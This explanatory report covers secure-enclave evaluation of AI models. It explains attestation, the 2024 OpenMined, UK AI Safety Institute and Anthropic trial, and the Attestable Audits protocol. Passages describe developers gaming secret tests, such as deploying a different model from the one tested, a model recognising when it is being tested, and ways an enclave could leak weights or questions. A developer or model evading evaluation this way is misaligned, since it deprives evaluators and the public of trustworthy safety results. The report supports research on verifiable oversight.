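# Testing AI models in secure enclaves when developer and evaluator distrust each other

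## What each side fears and what an enclave can prove

In an external evaluation, an outside organisation (the evaluator) tests an AI model built by another company (the developer). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use such tests when they assess a new model before release, mostly to learn whether it has dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer doesn't want to reveal the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) or its inference code (the software that runs it). The evaluator wants to keep its questions secret because the developer could train its next model on them.

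A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory to stop even the machine's operator from reading it, and can produce signed evidence of the software the enclave loaded. Since 2024 several groups have tried to use enclaves for evaluations in which the developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and only the results come out. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, has a separate heading for secure evaluation infrastructure.

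### Testing through an API, or handing over the weights

Most outside tests run through an API, which lets a program send text to a model on the developer's servers and get the answer back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as still typical. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but the developer receives every test question in readable form, and the evaluator has only the developer's word that nobody keeps a copy.

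Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing that passes through the API. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that it is unclear whether developers apply this to external evaluations or whether anyone could check. Because of this doubt, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the API.

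A leak can ruin an evaluator's test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two results on leaked benchmark questions. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on such questions, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that this contamination inflated scores, more so in larger models. Neither result concerns questions that a developer received through a confidential test, so they don't show how often developers have broken their word.

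The opposite arrangement is to give the evaluator a copy of the weights. The evaluator can then run its questions on its own machines, where the developer never sees them. The developer now takes the risk, because its most valuable asset is on a computer it does not control, and a stolen copy cannot be recalled. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable) in order to keep a benchmark secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a choice in which one side has to take on the risk. OpenMined writes the software it proposes as the solution, and its staff and Google's make up most of the team behind *Double Blind Evals*, so both accounts come from people with an interest in the alternative, though the dilemma itself is hard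 to dispute.

In a newer arrangement, which Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Embedded evaluators can examine internal permissions and staff practice, which remote tests mostly miss. Embedding does little to keep test questions secret, because the evaluator types them into the developer's machine.

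How sharply the two sides collide depends on how much of the model the test needs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths:

- With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data.
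- White-box access opens the model fully, including its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (how a change in each weight would change the result).

Deeper access to a model improves testing but increases the risk of leaking the developer's secrets. Token probabilities let an evaluator estimate a model's performance from fewer runs, but a skilled evaluator can also use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture. White-box methods can uncover dangerous capabilities that question-and-answer tests miss entirely, but they also make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, including weights in some cases.

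### What each side demands

The developer wants to keep its model's weights and architecture secret. The architecture is the type and arrangement of the model's layers, and a better one lets a competitor reach the same performance with less computation. The inference code is also sensitive, because part of a modern model's performance comes from elaborate procedures for generating answers, which companies guard closely. Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer will want some assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and protects whatever it learns.

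The evaluator has more concerns than the developer. It needs to keep its tests secret. It also needs to know that the model it tests is the one the developer deploys, since a developer has a motive to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more obliging one. Finally, it needs to know that nobody alters the results between the model's output and the final score.

The evaluator also needs bad results to become public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that outsiders usually cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A record can also mislead when every score in it is true. Trask and colleagues describe a company that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site,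 and published the best one.

| Demand | Test through the developer's API | Weights handed to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay with the developer | Yes | No |
| Architecture and inference code stay secret | Mostly, though token probabilities leak some details | No |
| Tests stay secret | On the developer's word | Yes |
| The tested model is the deployed one | On the developer's word | The evaluator knows which file it tested, but not which file serves the public |
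| Results are unaltered | On the developer's word | Yes, as far as the evaluator is concerned; outsiders rely on the evaluator |
| Bad results come out | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

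### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict formally. Let D be the developer and E the evaluator, and let I_D and I_E be everything each knows. Each has a private set, P_D or P_E, the part of its own information that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, R_D or R_E, the part of the *other's* information that it needs for the evaluation to go ahead.

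A privacy problem exists when the evaluator needs information that the developer wants to keep private (P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), or the reverse (P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅). If both are true, the problem is mutual. Information here includes facts, methods, access to files and models, and assurances, such as confirmation that a stated model version is the true one.

Take an evaluator with 500 secret questions about handling pathogens, who wants to read the model's activations as well as its answers:

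- P_D = {weights, architecture, activations}
- R_E = {answers, activations, proof of the model version}
- P_E = {questions, marking scheme}
- R_D = {evidence that the evaluator keeps to the agreed subject}

P_D ∩ R_E contains the activations, so there is a problem in that direction. Whether there is also one in the other direction depends on what evidence the developer will accept. If it insists on a log of everything the evaluator types, the test questions enter R_D, P_E ∩ R_D is no longer empty, and the problem is mutual. If it would accept a program that both sides trust and that blocks off-topic requests, the questions no longer belong in R_D. Bucknall and colleagues similarly observe that developers may have no need to read test questions for their own sake, but that their wish to supervise the evaluator pushes them towards doing so. An enclave would help here by providing assurance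 about a secret without revealing it.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Bucknall and colleagues use as a comparison, illustrates why evaluators hide tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation, software in certain cars tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, inputs that matched the parameters of the federal test procedure. When they indicated that no test was under way, the car's emission controls underperformed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have written such precise software without knowing the test in detail. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, whereas a car maker has to build the cheating software into a car before handing it over.

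A developer can sometimes game a test knowing only how the evaluator will score it. If the developer learns that the evaluator will judge a classifier by the share of true cases it catches, it can tune the classifier to flag nearly everything. This raises the score but also produces more false alarms, which don't affect the score.

The comparison is limited because secrecy between the two organisations doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. Volkswagen's cars detected the test themselves, and an AI model may do the same from the wording of a question, without its developer's help.

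Bucknall and colleagues answer two objections to hiding tests. One is that evaluations need scrutiny too, because a secret test may be a bad one, so their contents should be open to the developer and even to the public. They find this compelling but argue that tests need not be either all secret or all open. An accreditation body could inspect evaluators and vouch for their quality, or openness could vary with the subject, with national-security tests kept secret and others published. This answer is reasonable, but accreditation adds another party that everyone has to trust.

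The other objection is that developers know their models best and can help an evaluator who shows them the test. After ARC (now METR) audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour had they known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the evaluator could get most of that benefit from deeper access to the model or more information about it. The evaluator might spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they think independence may justify that. Developers are reluctant to give deeper access, however, so the reply works only if someone finds a way to grant it without the leaks that usually come with it.

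### What the law asks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI ("GPAI") models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and developers may show compliance in other ways. Enforcement was scheduled to start on 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the Code commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already found safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. Evaluation teams are to have adequate access, including to activations and gradients "as appropriate", and the Code says at least 20 business days is suitable for most tests.

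The Code does not define how much access is adequate for a given model. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors believe (this is their interpretation, not the Commission's) that black-box access with minimal information matches what the Code calls "best practice", grey-box access matches "state of the art", and white-box access matches "more innovative" methods.

Signatories to the European Commission's Code promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission, but the Code provides no way to check that they comply. It recommends enclaves only for the developer's secret, saying that unreleased weights should be protected while in use, where appropriate, with "hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments".

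Illinois has gone further in making outside review compulsory, but it requires a different kind of review. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and that California and New York, which regulated large AI developers earlier, have no comparable audit duty. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers with revenues above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act's framework and disclosure rules.

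The developer must not tie the auditor's pay to the findings, and it must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. This partly meets the evaluator's last demand, that bad results be made public. The security provisions all favour the developer, which can insist that the review take place on its own premises and forbid the auditor to take notes or copies. The Act's audit provisions contain nothing about secret test questions, and a compliance auditor might not have any.

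### How an enclave works

Anyone who rents a computer normally has to trust the host, whoever has physical or administrative control of the machine. The host can read the machine's memory. It can also run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back made-up results. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* links growing interest in hardware protection to cloud computing, where another party routinely has this privileged access. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* names three properties that an enclave has and an ordinary program lacks. Even the kernel, the core of the operating system, cannot access the enclave's memory. Debugging tools that could watch or change the running program are disabled. The enclave can also sign a proof that it is running the expected code.

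The chain of proof starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the chip makes a separate, temporary key for encrypting memory. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the mechanism, the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. A host that copies the memory in the meantime gets gibberish. (The RAND page also passes on a vendor's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which researchers have refuted with physical attacks on current chips.)

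As the software loads, the system measures it by computing a cryptographic hash of each file. This measurement is a short string that changes if the file changes, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. Each layer hashes the next before handing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, so the measurements cover the whole stack. The system can measure data in the same way, including a file of model weights.

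The hardware now puts the measurements into a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed report is the attestation, and the person or service that checks it is the verifier. Trask and colleagues have the verifier do three things:

1. It follows the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate, to make sure that the report comes from real hardware.
2. It looks for its own nonce, a random number that it sent to the enclave beforehand and uses only once. Without this, a dishonest host could run the right software on Monday, save the report, and show it again on Tuesday while running something else.
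3. It compares the measurements with the values it expects for the software it has agreed to.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. Anyone who uses that key to set up an encrypted connection knows that the connection ends inside that enclave, not at another machine that merely has a valid report.

The developer can store the weights on the machine in encrypted form, which the host cannot use, and hand over the decryption key only after the attestation has passed. The evaluator can do the same with its questions. Handing over the key is called key release. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, also puts the attestation check before the release of any secret.

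So far this protects one customer from a host, but a model evaluation has two customers who also distrust each other. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave can serve both with a classic puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with an open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the attestation to confirm that only this program is running, and then send their numbers. It does not matter who started the enclave. In a model evaluation, a model and a set of questions replace the two balances, and a score replaces the answer. Trask and colleagues call this a double-blind evaluation.

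### What a measurement leaves open

A measurement identifies the software that the enclave loaded. It does not show whether that software is harmless or prevent it from changing afterwards. If the enclave's operating system includes a remote-login service and has no firewall, an administrator can log in after the hardware has signed the report and edit the program, and the report will still pass every check. If the enclave runs a program that the evaluator cannot read, that program may copy the questions and send them out. Its measurement will still be correct, because the code that leaks the questions is the code that was measured. Both examples come from Trask and colleagues, who conclude that the software inside has to be open to inspection or otherwise trusted, with remote login disabled and outgoing messages removed or tightly limited.

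Inspecting source code helps only if the enclave loaded a program built from that code. Reproducible builds make this checkable, because anyone who compiles the published source gets an identical file and therefore an identical measurement. An evaluator can read the source, then compile it and compare hashes, or have somebody it trusts do so. If the developer has substituted different code, one honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough to expose the substitution.

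The trusted computing base is everything, including hardware and firmware, that must behave correctly for the guarantees to hold. A flaw in any layer can undo the protection. The lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in microcode, are closed source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that this requires little extra trust, because the customer already relies on the manufacturer for the signature. The microcode is also the same for every user, so a host cannot give one victim a special version, and a verifier can refuse versions that are too old. They say a host would need the manufacturer's help to cheat, though they grant that this holds only as long as the secrets in the chip stay secret.

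An attested test cannot meet two of the evaluator's demands on its own. The first is proof that the public gets the model that was tested. A hash of the weights identifies the tested model, but someone still has to obtain a matching hash from the system that serves the public. The second is that bad results be published. A signature can prove that a published score is genuine, but it cannot force anyone to publish the score, and whoever launches the enclave can switch it off, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge.

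The hardest conflict is over the inference code. The developer has to bring its own code into the enclave and wants to keep it secret, but the evaluator needs to know that the code will not leak the test questions. The two millionaires did not have this problem, because their only secrets were two numbers and both could read the whole program. In the notation of Bucknall and colleagues, the inference code lies in P_D ∩ R_E even for a plain black-box test. When Google DeepMind put a Gemini model into an enclave in 2026, the evaluator went ahead knowing that nobody outside Google had been able to inspect all of the code.

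## The 2024 trial by OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic

In 2024, OpenMined ran the first practical attempt to evaluate a model this way with an AI company on one side and a government body on the other. Staff from Anthropic took part as the developer and staff from the UK AI Safety Institute as the evaluator. The institute grew out of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which had already made OpenMined one of its 11 technical partners. The model and the questions placed in the enclave were public files standing in for confidential ones. Google DeepMind has since taken part in a test with real secrets, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

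In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, their account of the trial, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues claim only that it was the first practical test, across two organisations, of enclaves built on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Some months earlier, *TRUCE* (2024) had presented an open-source platform on which the owner of a model and the owner of a private dataset could choose between five ways of running a test, one of which used an enclave.

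### The set-up

The trial used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, instead of Anthropic's own models. The test data was five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, rather than the institute's confidential datasets.

The enclave ran on a machine in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft was the host. The machine had an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, a technology that gives each virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others) its own key for encrypting memory. It also had an H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) to support enclaves. GPUs do most of the arithmetic in a large AI model. Microsoft says the enclave on this type of machine covers both the virtual machine and the attached GPU, which matters because a model has to move onto the GPU to run at a useful speed.

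Anthropic and the institute each set up a small cluster of servers running a Datasite, a server program from OpenMined's PySyft software that stores an organisation's confidential files and controls what outsiders may do with them. The model and the questions stayed on these Datasites until both sides had approved a test. To connect the Datasites and the enclave, the parties had to open their firewalls to one another, and each had to explicitly approve the connection.

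### Mock assets and joint approval

Someone has to write the code that feeds the questions to the model and scores the answers, and that person can't see both the questions and the model. OpenMined's solution is the mock asset, a fabricated file with the same structure as the real one. A mock biology test, for example, would have columns for questions and answers, both filled with invented text. Code that runs on the mock should also run on the real file.

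The idea came from an earlier design for cases where only one side has secrets, described in OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. An outside auditor downloads mock data, writes code against it and sends the code to the company, which decides whether to run it on the real data. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how the video platform Dailymotion used this method in 2023 with researchers who wanted to know whether its recommendation system favoured sexually suggestive videos. The researchers wrote their code on mock data, Dailymotion reviewed and ran it, and the results showed that the system did not favour these videos disproportionately. Dailymotion could run the code on its own server because the researchers had brought no secret data. When both sides have secrets, the computation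 has to happen somewhere that neither controls, and both have to approve it.

In the 2024 trial this took four steps:

1. **Inspecting the mocks.** A researcher looked at the mock model and the mock dataset to see what kind of test was possible.
2. **Submitting the code.** The researcher wrote the evaluation in Python and submitted it with a set of policies, which specified how and under what conditions the code could use the real assets. The code could include software packages from third parties. According to Beers and Toner, the evaluation code came from the institute.
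3. **Approval by both parties.** Anthropic and the institute separately reviewed the code, the policies and the settings for the run. They could also check the enclave's attestation against the values they expected. Each then signed its approval of all the code that would run, without seeing the other's data. A shared log let both of them review every action in the project.
4. **Execution and shutdown.** The two Datasites sent the real assets to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and the enclave ran the approved code. Only the researcher who had started the test received the result. The enclave then shut down and the software removed whatever remained in it.

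The third step is needed because attestation cannot show that a program is harmless. If the evaluation code contained a line that copied the weights into the results file, Anthropic would have to notice it before signing.

### Twenty-eight minutes, or under two hours

Writing and approving the computation and getting the result took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone involved on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 per cent. Human work took up nearly all the rest, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues consider the main finding. They say future research has to find ways for organisations to avoid the half-hour of negotiation.

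Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and the dataset were in the enclave. This doesn't strictly contradict OpenMined's figure of 28 minutes, but by OpenMined's timing, the part they describe should have taken less than 71 seconds. They may have meant a loose upper limit, or a longer session that included the review, but neither source explains the gap. Beers and Toner cite OpenMined's account as their source for the trial, so OpenMined's more precise figures are probably the ones to use.

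The 28 minutes do not include setting up the servers or getting permission to take part. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had planned to judge the method partly by its bureaucratic burden, the time each organisation needed to collect internal approvals, but they published no figure. An evaluator planning a real test would probably find that figure more useful than the length of the call.

The 71 seconds are a poor guide to larger tests, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the trial used only five questions. In their report on the later test, Trask and colleagues cite the 2024 trial as evidence that the main bottleneck is now human coordination rather than the computing overhead of enclaves. They may well be right, since separate measurements found that the H100 slows by less than 5 per cent in enclave mode. But the 2024 trial is weak evidence for this, because it involved so little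 computing that coordination was bound to take up most of the time.

*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* supports the same conclusion, but it is not independent evidence because it comes from a designer who led work on an OpenMined platform and whose ideas informed the trial. The designer held interviews and workshops with AI companies, non-profits and researchers between 2021 and 2023. Participants were interested in enclaves but struggled to interpret the low-level security guarantees and to work out how an agreed policy would be enforced. One resulting prototype let each organisation vote "yay" or "nay" on a proposed computation and negotiate in a chat window.

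### Whom each party trusted

The developer and the evaluator relied on the same machine, and could check only some of its parts for themselves.

| Part of the system | Who made or ran it | Could the two parties check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and its firmware | AMD | No |
| GPU and its firmware | NVIDIA | No |
| Software layer beneath the enclave's operating system | Microsoft | No, it was closed source |
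| Attestation check on the virtual machine | Microsoft | They could have used another verifier |
| Attestation check on the GPU | NVIDIA | They could have used another verifier |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Yes, it is open source |
| Evaluation code | The institute | Yes, both read it |

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write that their design does not require anyone to trust the cloud provider or the holder of the cloud account. That reasonably describes the purpose of enclaves, but it overstates the protection provided by the machine they used.

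Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services did the checking, which makes them "verifiers" in the standard vocabulary. OpenMined's team calls them "relying parties", a term that normally means whoever acts on the result of the check, here Anthropic and the institute. One of the two services belonged to the host, which matters because a dishonest verifier could approve an enclave running the wrong software. The team answers that anyone could run such a service, although the parties would still have to trust whoever did.

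Changing the verifier would have removed only part of the dependence on Microsoft. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of enclaves in the big commercial clouds, found that an Azure virtual machine with SEV-SNP has no direct access to the hardware that signs attestations. It goes through a layer of Microsoft software inside the enclave. Microsoft confirms that the hardware's report includes a measurement of this layer. But the code was closed source when Eisoldt and colleagues examined it, so nobody outside the company could rebuild it and find out what the measurement stood for. (Microsoft was developing an open-source version, not yet in use.)

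They found a second weakness. This layer requests the hardware's report once, when the machine starts, and stores it. A verifier that asks for the report later gets the stored copy and cannot add a nonce, the one-time number that shows a report is fresh. Microsoft's attestation service can put a nonce into its own signed verdict, but this proves only that the verdict is recent.

The survey did not cover the H100 machine. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they used a "confidential container" on Azure, which is the name of a separate Microsoft product. That product can get reports directly from the hardware, but Eisoldt and colleagues found closed-source Microsoft software at its base too, and concluded that customers must trust Microsoft in both cases.

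On Azure as the survey describes it, Microsoft could in principle have broken the enclave alone, by shipping a layer that leaked data and publishing its hash as the correct one. That weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the host and the chip maker would have to conspire to break them. Nothing suggests that Microsoft leaked any data this way, or that anyone would have had reason to for GPT-2. But a developer deciding whether to upload its best model would still have to trust Microsoft.

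NVIDIA's role raises a smaller worry, because the company is vouching for its own product. NVIDIA says its service compares evidence from the GPU with reference values from another NVIDIA service, then signs the result. However, both parties already depended on NVIDIA to build the chip honestly, and NVIDIA did not control the machine.

The parties also learned things about each other that a real developer and evaluator might want to hide. The institute's researcher could see the model's full architecture, so the weights were the only part of the model kept secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues hoped to fix this with deferred execution, in which a researcher writes instructions for a model without seeing its internal structure and the system carries them out later. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, which revealed the method of testing but not the questions, and a developer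 who knows how a test is scored can sometimes prepare for it. The problem of letting each side hide code from the other was left for the later test.

Joint approval also gives the developer a veto. Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's procedure had let the model's owner refuse any question in every deployment up to then. They suggest legislation as a fallback, such as a proposed US law that would make social media companies open internal data to vetted researchers. If Anthropic had read the code, disliked the test and declined to sign, the enclave could not have helped the institute. The trial also did not oblige anyone to publish the outcome, whereas TRUCE posts results to a public leaderboard. Nothing in the trial linked the model in the enclave to one that the public uses, though Beers and Toner list such a link as a possible future feature.

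### What public stand-ins can and cannot test

OpenMined now says that the trial produced useful feedback but missed the "central milestone" of two organisations using enclaves to protect their actual confidential assets. A leak of GPT-2 would not have harmed Anthropic, since anyone can download the model, and the institute's five questions were already public too. Bucknall and colleagues put the training cost of the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and a company's security and legal staff have to be convinced before they let such a model onto a machine outside their control. Anthropic's staff did not have to make that decision in this trial.

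The stakes also affect how carefully people review code. A reviewer who risks losing only a public file can approve code in half an hour, but might want several days and a second opinion if real weights were at risk. The 28 minutes are therefore better treated as a minimum than as an estimate for real evaluations. Neither party had anything to gain by cheating, so the trial could not show whether the review would catch a party that tried.

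Starting with public files was still sensible, because it let two cautious organisations rehearse the whole procedure and find out what was missing before they put anything valuable at risk. PySyft was also young, and a UK government catalogue entry, *OpenMined*, had warned that it was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Participants complained about how much technical detail they had to take in, and asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without showing the certificates behind it.

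Beers and Toner draw a much stronger conclusion. They write that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed" and that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. OpenMined thanks their institution, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as one of PySyft's early supporters. The trial doesn't support that much confidence. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues themselves listed hiding the architecture as unfinished research, along with a risk that could not be observed on a single GPU. When a large model is spread over many GPUs, the timing of the messages between them may reveal how the model is built.

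## Attestable Audits: a signed test result that outsiders can check

The 2024 trial gave outsiders no way to check its result or to link the tested model to one that people use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that addresses both problems. An enclave signs a statement that links a model, a test and a score, and publishes it in a transparency log, a public record that can be added to but not changed. People who use the model later can get a second signed statement, which links each reply to the model that received the score.

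The evaluator supplies the questions and a program that marks the answers. A regulator sees the whole test in advance and agrees to it, but the developer never sees it. The University of Cambridge team also built a prototype and measured its cost.

### One model through the three protocols

Suppose the developer's model is called Wren and the evaluator has 500 secret questions. The hashes in this example are shortened to four characters; real ones have 64 or more.

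The design has three protocols (prepare, audit and inference), which begin in much the same way. The enclave starts from a published, open-source image, the complete package of software it loads. Anyone sending secret files checks the enclave's attestation against that image, then encrypts the files with a fresh key that only this enclave can recover.

**Prepare** is an optional step for models that are too big for the enclave that will run the test. The developer uploads Wren and the enclave quantises it, storing each weight in fewer bits. This shrinks the file but usually makes the model slightly worse. The enclave hashes the full weights (a41f) and the reduced ones (7c02), signs the two hashes together and publishes the attestation. It then sends the encrypted reduced model back to the developer and shuts down. Outsiders now have evidence that the weights behind 7c02 are a quantised copy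 of those behind a41f, without seeing either file.

**Audit** is the test itself. The developer uploads the reduced Wren, and the evaluator uploads the marking program and the questions. The enclave puts the model and the marking program into a sandbox, a closed-off area where untrusted code can't interfere with the software that computes the hashes. The marking program runs the questions through the model and returns one overall result, say 62 per cent. The enclave hashes the program and the questions together (e95b), then signs and publishes a statement that links the hashes 7c02 and e95b to the result.

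**Inference** lets the public use Wren. A new enclave downloads the two earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own. The developer uploads the full Wren, and the enclave shuts down unless the file's hash is a41f. A user sends an encrypted prompt, and the enclave returns the model's reply with a signed receipt.

| Protocol | What the enclave signs | In the example | Who gets it |
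|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Hashes of the full and the reduced weights | a41f → 7c02 | Everyone, through the log |
| Audit | Hash of the tested weights, hash of the test, score | 7c02 + e95b → 62% | Everyone, through the log |
| Inference | Hash of the weights, prompt, reply, score | a41f + prompt → reply, 62% | The user |

To check a reply, the user verifies the signature on the receipt and follows the hashes. The receipt contains a41f, the first log entry links a41f to 7c02, and the second links 7c02 to the score. If the developer changes even one weight after the audit, the hash no longer matches and the enclave won't run the model. If the evaluator swaps in different questions, the log shows a hash other than e95b, which identifies the version the regulator approved. A user who gets a harmful reply can show the receipt to a regulator, and the developer can't plausibly deny that its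 audited model wrote it.

The hardware does only part of this work. The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, a product of Amazon's cloud business AWS, and AWS describes the first measurement of such an enclave as a hash of its image file. The weights are too large to fit in the image, so they arrive after the enclave has started and the hardware never measures them. The open-source program inside has to hash them and hand the hashes over for signing. Anything the program forgets to hash remains unproven. The security firm Trail of Bits ran into this problem when it audited the enclaves in which WhatsApp processes private messages with AI. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". (Meta fixed the flaws before launch.)

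The published pseudocode for the audit protocol contains a mistake of this kind. According to the paper's text, the attestation binds the score to the two hashes, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the score next to them. If a programmer followed it literally, anyone who controlled the connection to the log could change a score of 62 per cent to 92, and the signature check would still pass. This is almost certainly a slip, since the pseudocode has another error a few lines earlier, where it uses the developer's key to decrypt the evaluator's files. It is easy to fix, because a score needs only a few bytes and AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* specifies up to 1,024 bytes of additional signed data in each attestation.

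### Six goals, and whom they serve

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals, which serve different parties.

| Goal | What it requires | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code | Evaluator and users |
| Audit verifiability | Each result belongs to an approved version of the test | Regulator and public, and the developer, in case the evaluator switches tests |
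| Confidentiality | Weights and tests stay secret | Developer (weights) and evaluator (tests) |
| Transparency | The enclave's image, its build steps and all the hashes are public | Anyone who wants to check |
| Statelessness | Each session starts with empty memory and leaves nothing behind | Users, whose prompts might otherwise linger |
| Output verifiability | A user can prove which model wrote a reply | Users, and a regulator who hears their complaints |

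Transparency depends on whether outsiders can link the published source code to the image that the enclave loaded. Reproducible builds are the usual way to establish this link. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes another, in which the code is compiled inside an enclave.

This design gives the evaluator more secrecy than the UK institute had in 2024, when Anthropic read and approved the evaluation code. But the developer has to let a program it has never seen run next to its weights. The sandbox stops that program from tampering with the hashes, and allowing it to return only one aggregated result should stop it from leaking much. However, the pseudocode doesn't limit the size of that result. If the enclave accepted a "score" of several megabytes, a dishonest evaluator could hide pieces of the weights in it. A developer should therefore check the enclave's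 image, which it can read, for a strict size limit.

The same limit would protect the evaluator. The developer may keep its model code secret and run it in the sandbox, where the code must read the questions. If only a few bytes leave the enclave, the code has little opportunity to leak them. This partly resolves the conflict over inference code, but only because the test outputs nothing except a number. An evaluator who wanted to read the model's full answers would have to let much more data out of the enclave.

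Outsiders also have to trust the regulator. They can confirm that the test with hash e95b produced 62 per cent, but they can't tell from the hash whether the questions were any good. If the evaluator later retires the questions and publishes them, outsiders can judge them then, because anyone can hash the files and compare the result with e95b.

In the prototype, everyone has to trust Amazon. Amazon owns the machine, its hypervisor (the software that separates virtual machines from one another) supplies the measurements, and the signatures rely on its own certificates. At least in the 2024 trial the host and the chip makers were different companies. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on AWS, but they also claim that full memory encryption protects the data from physical attackers. That was probably untrue of the m5 machine they used. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* does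 not include m5 in its list of machine types with encrypted memory, and ZDNet's *AWS announces EC2 M6i using Ice Lake Xeon Scalable processors* describes memory encryption as a feature of the next generation. A newer machine would provide memory encryption without any change to the protocols.

### What the prototype cost

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, each stored in 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summarising documents) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they also ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

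| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU (NVIDIA L40S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
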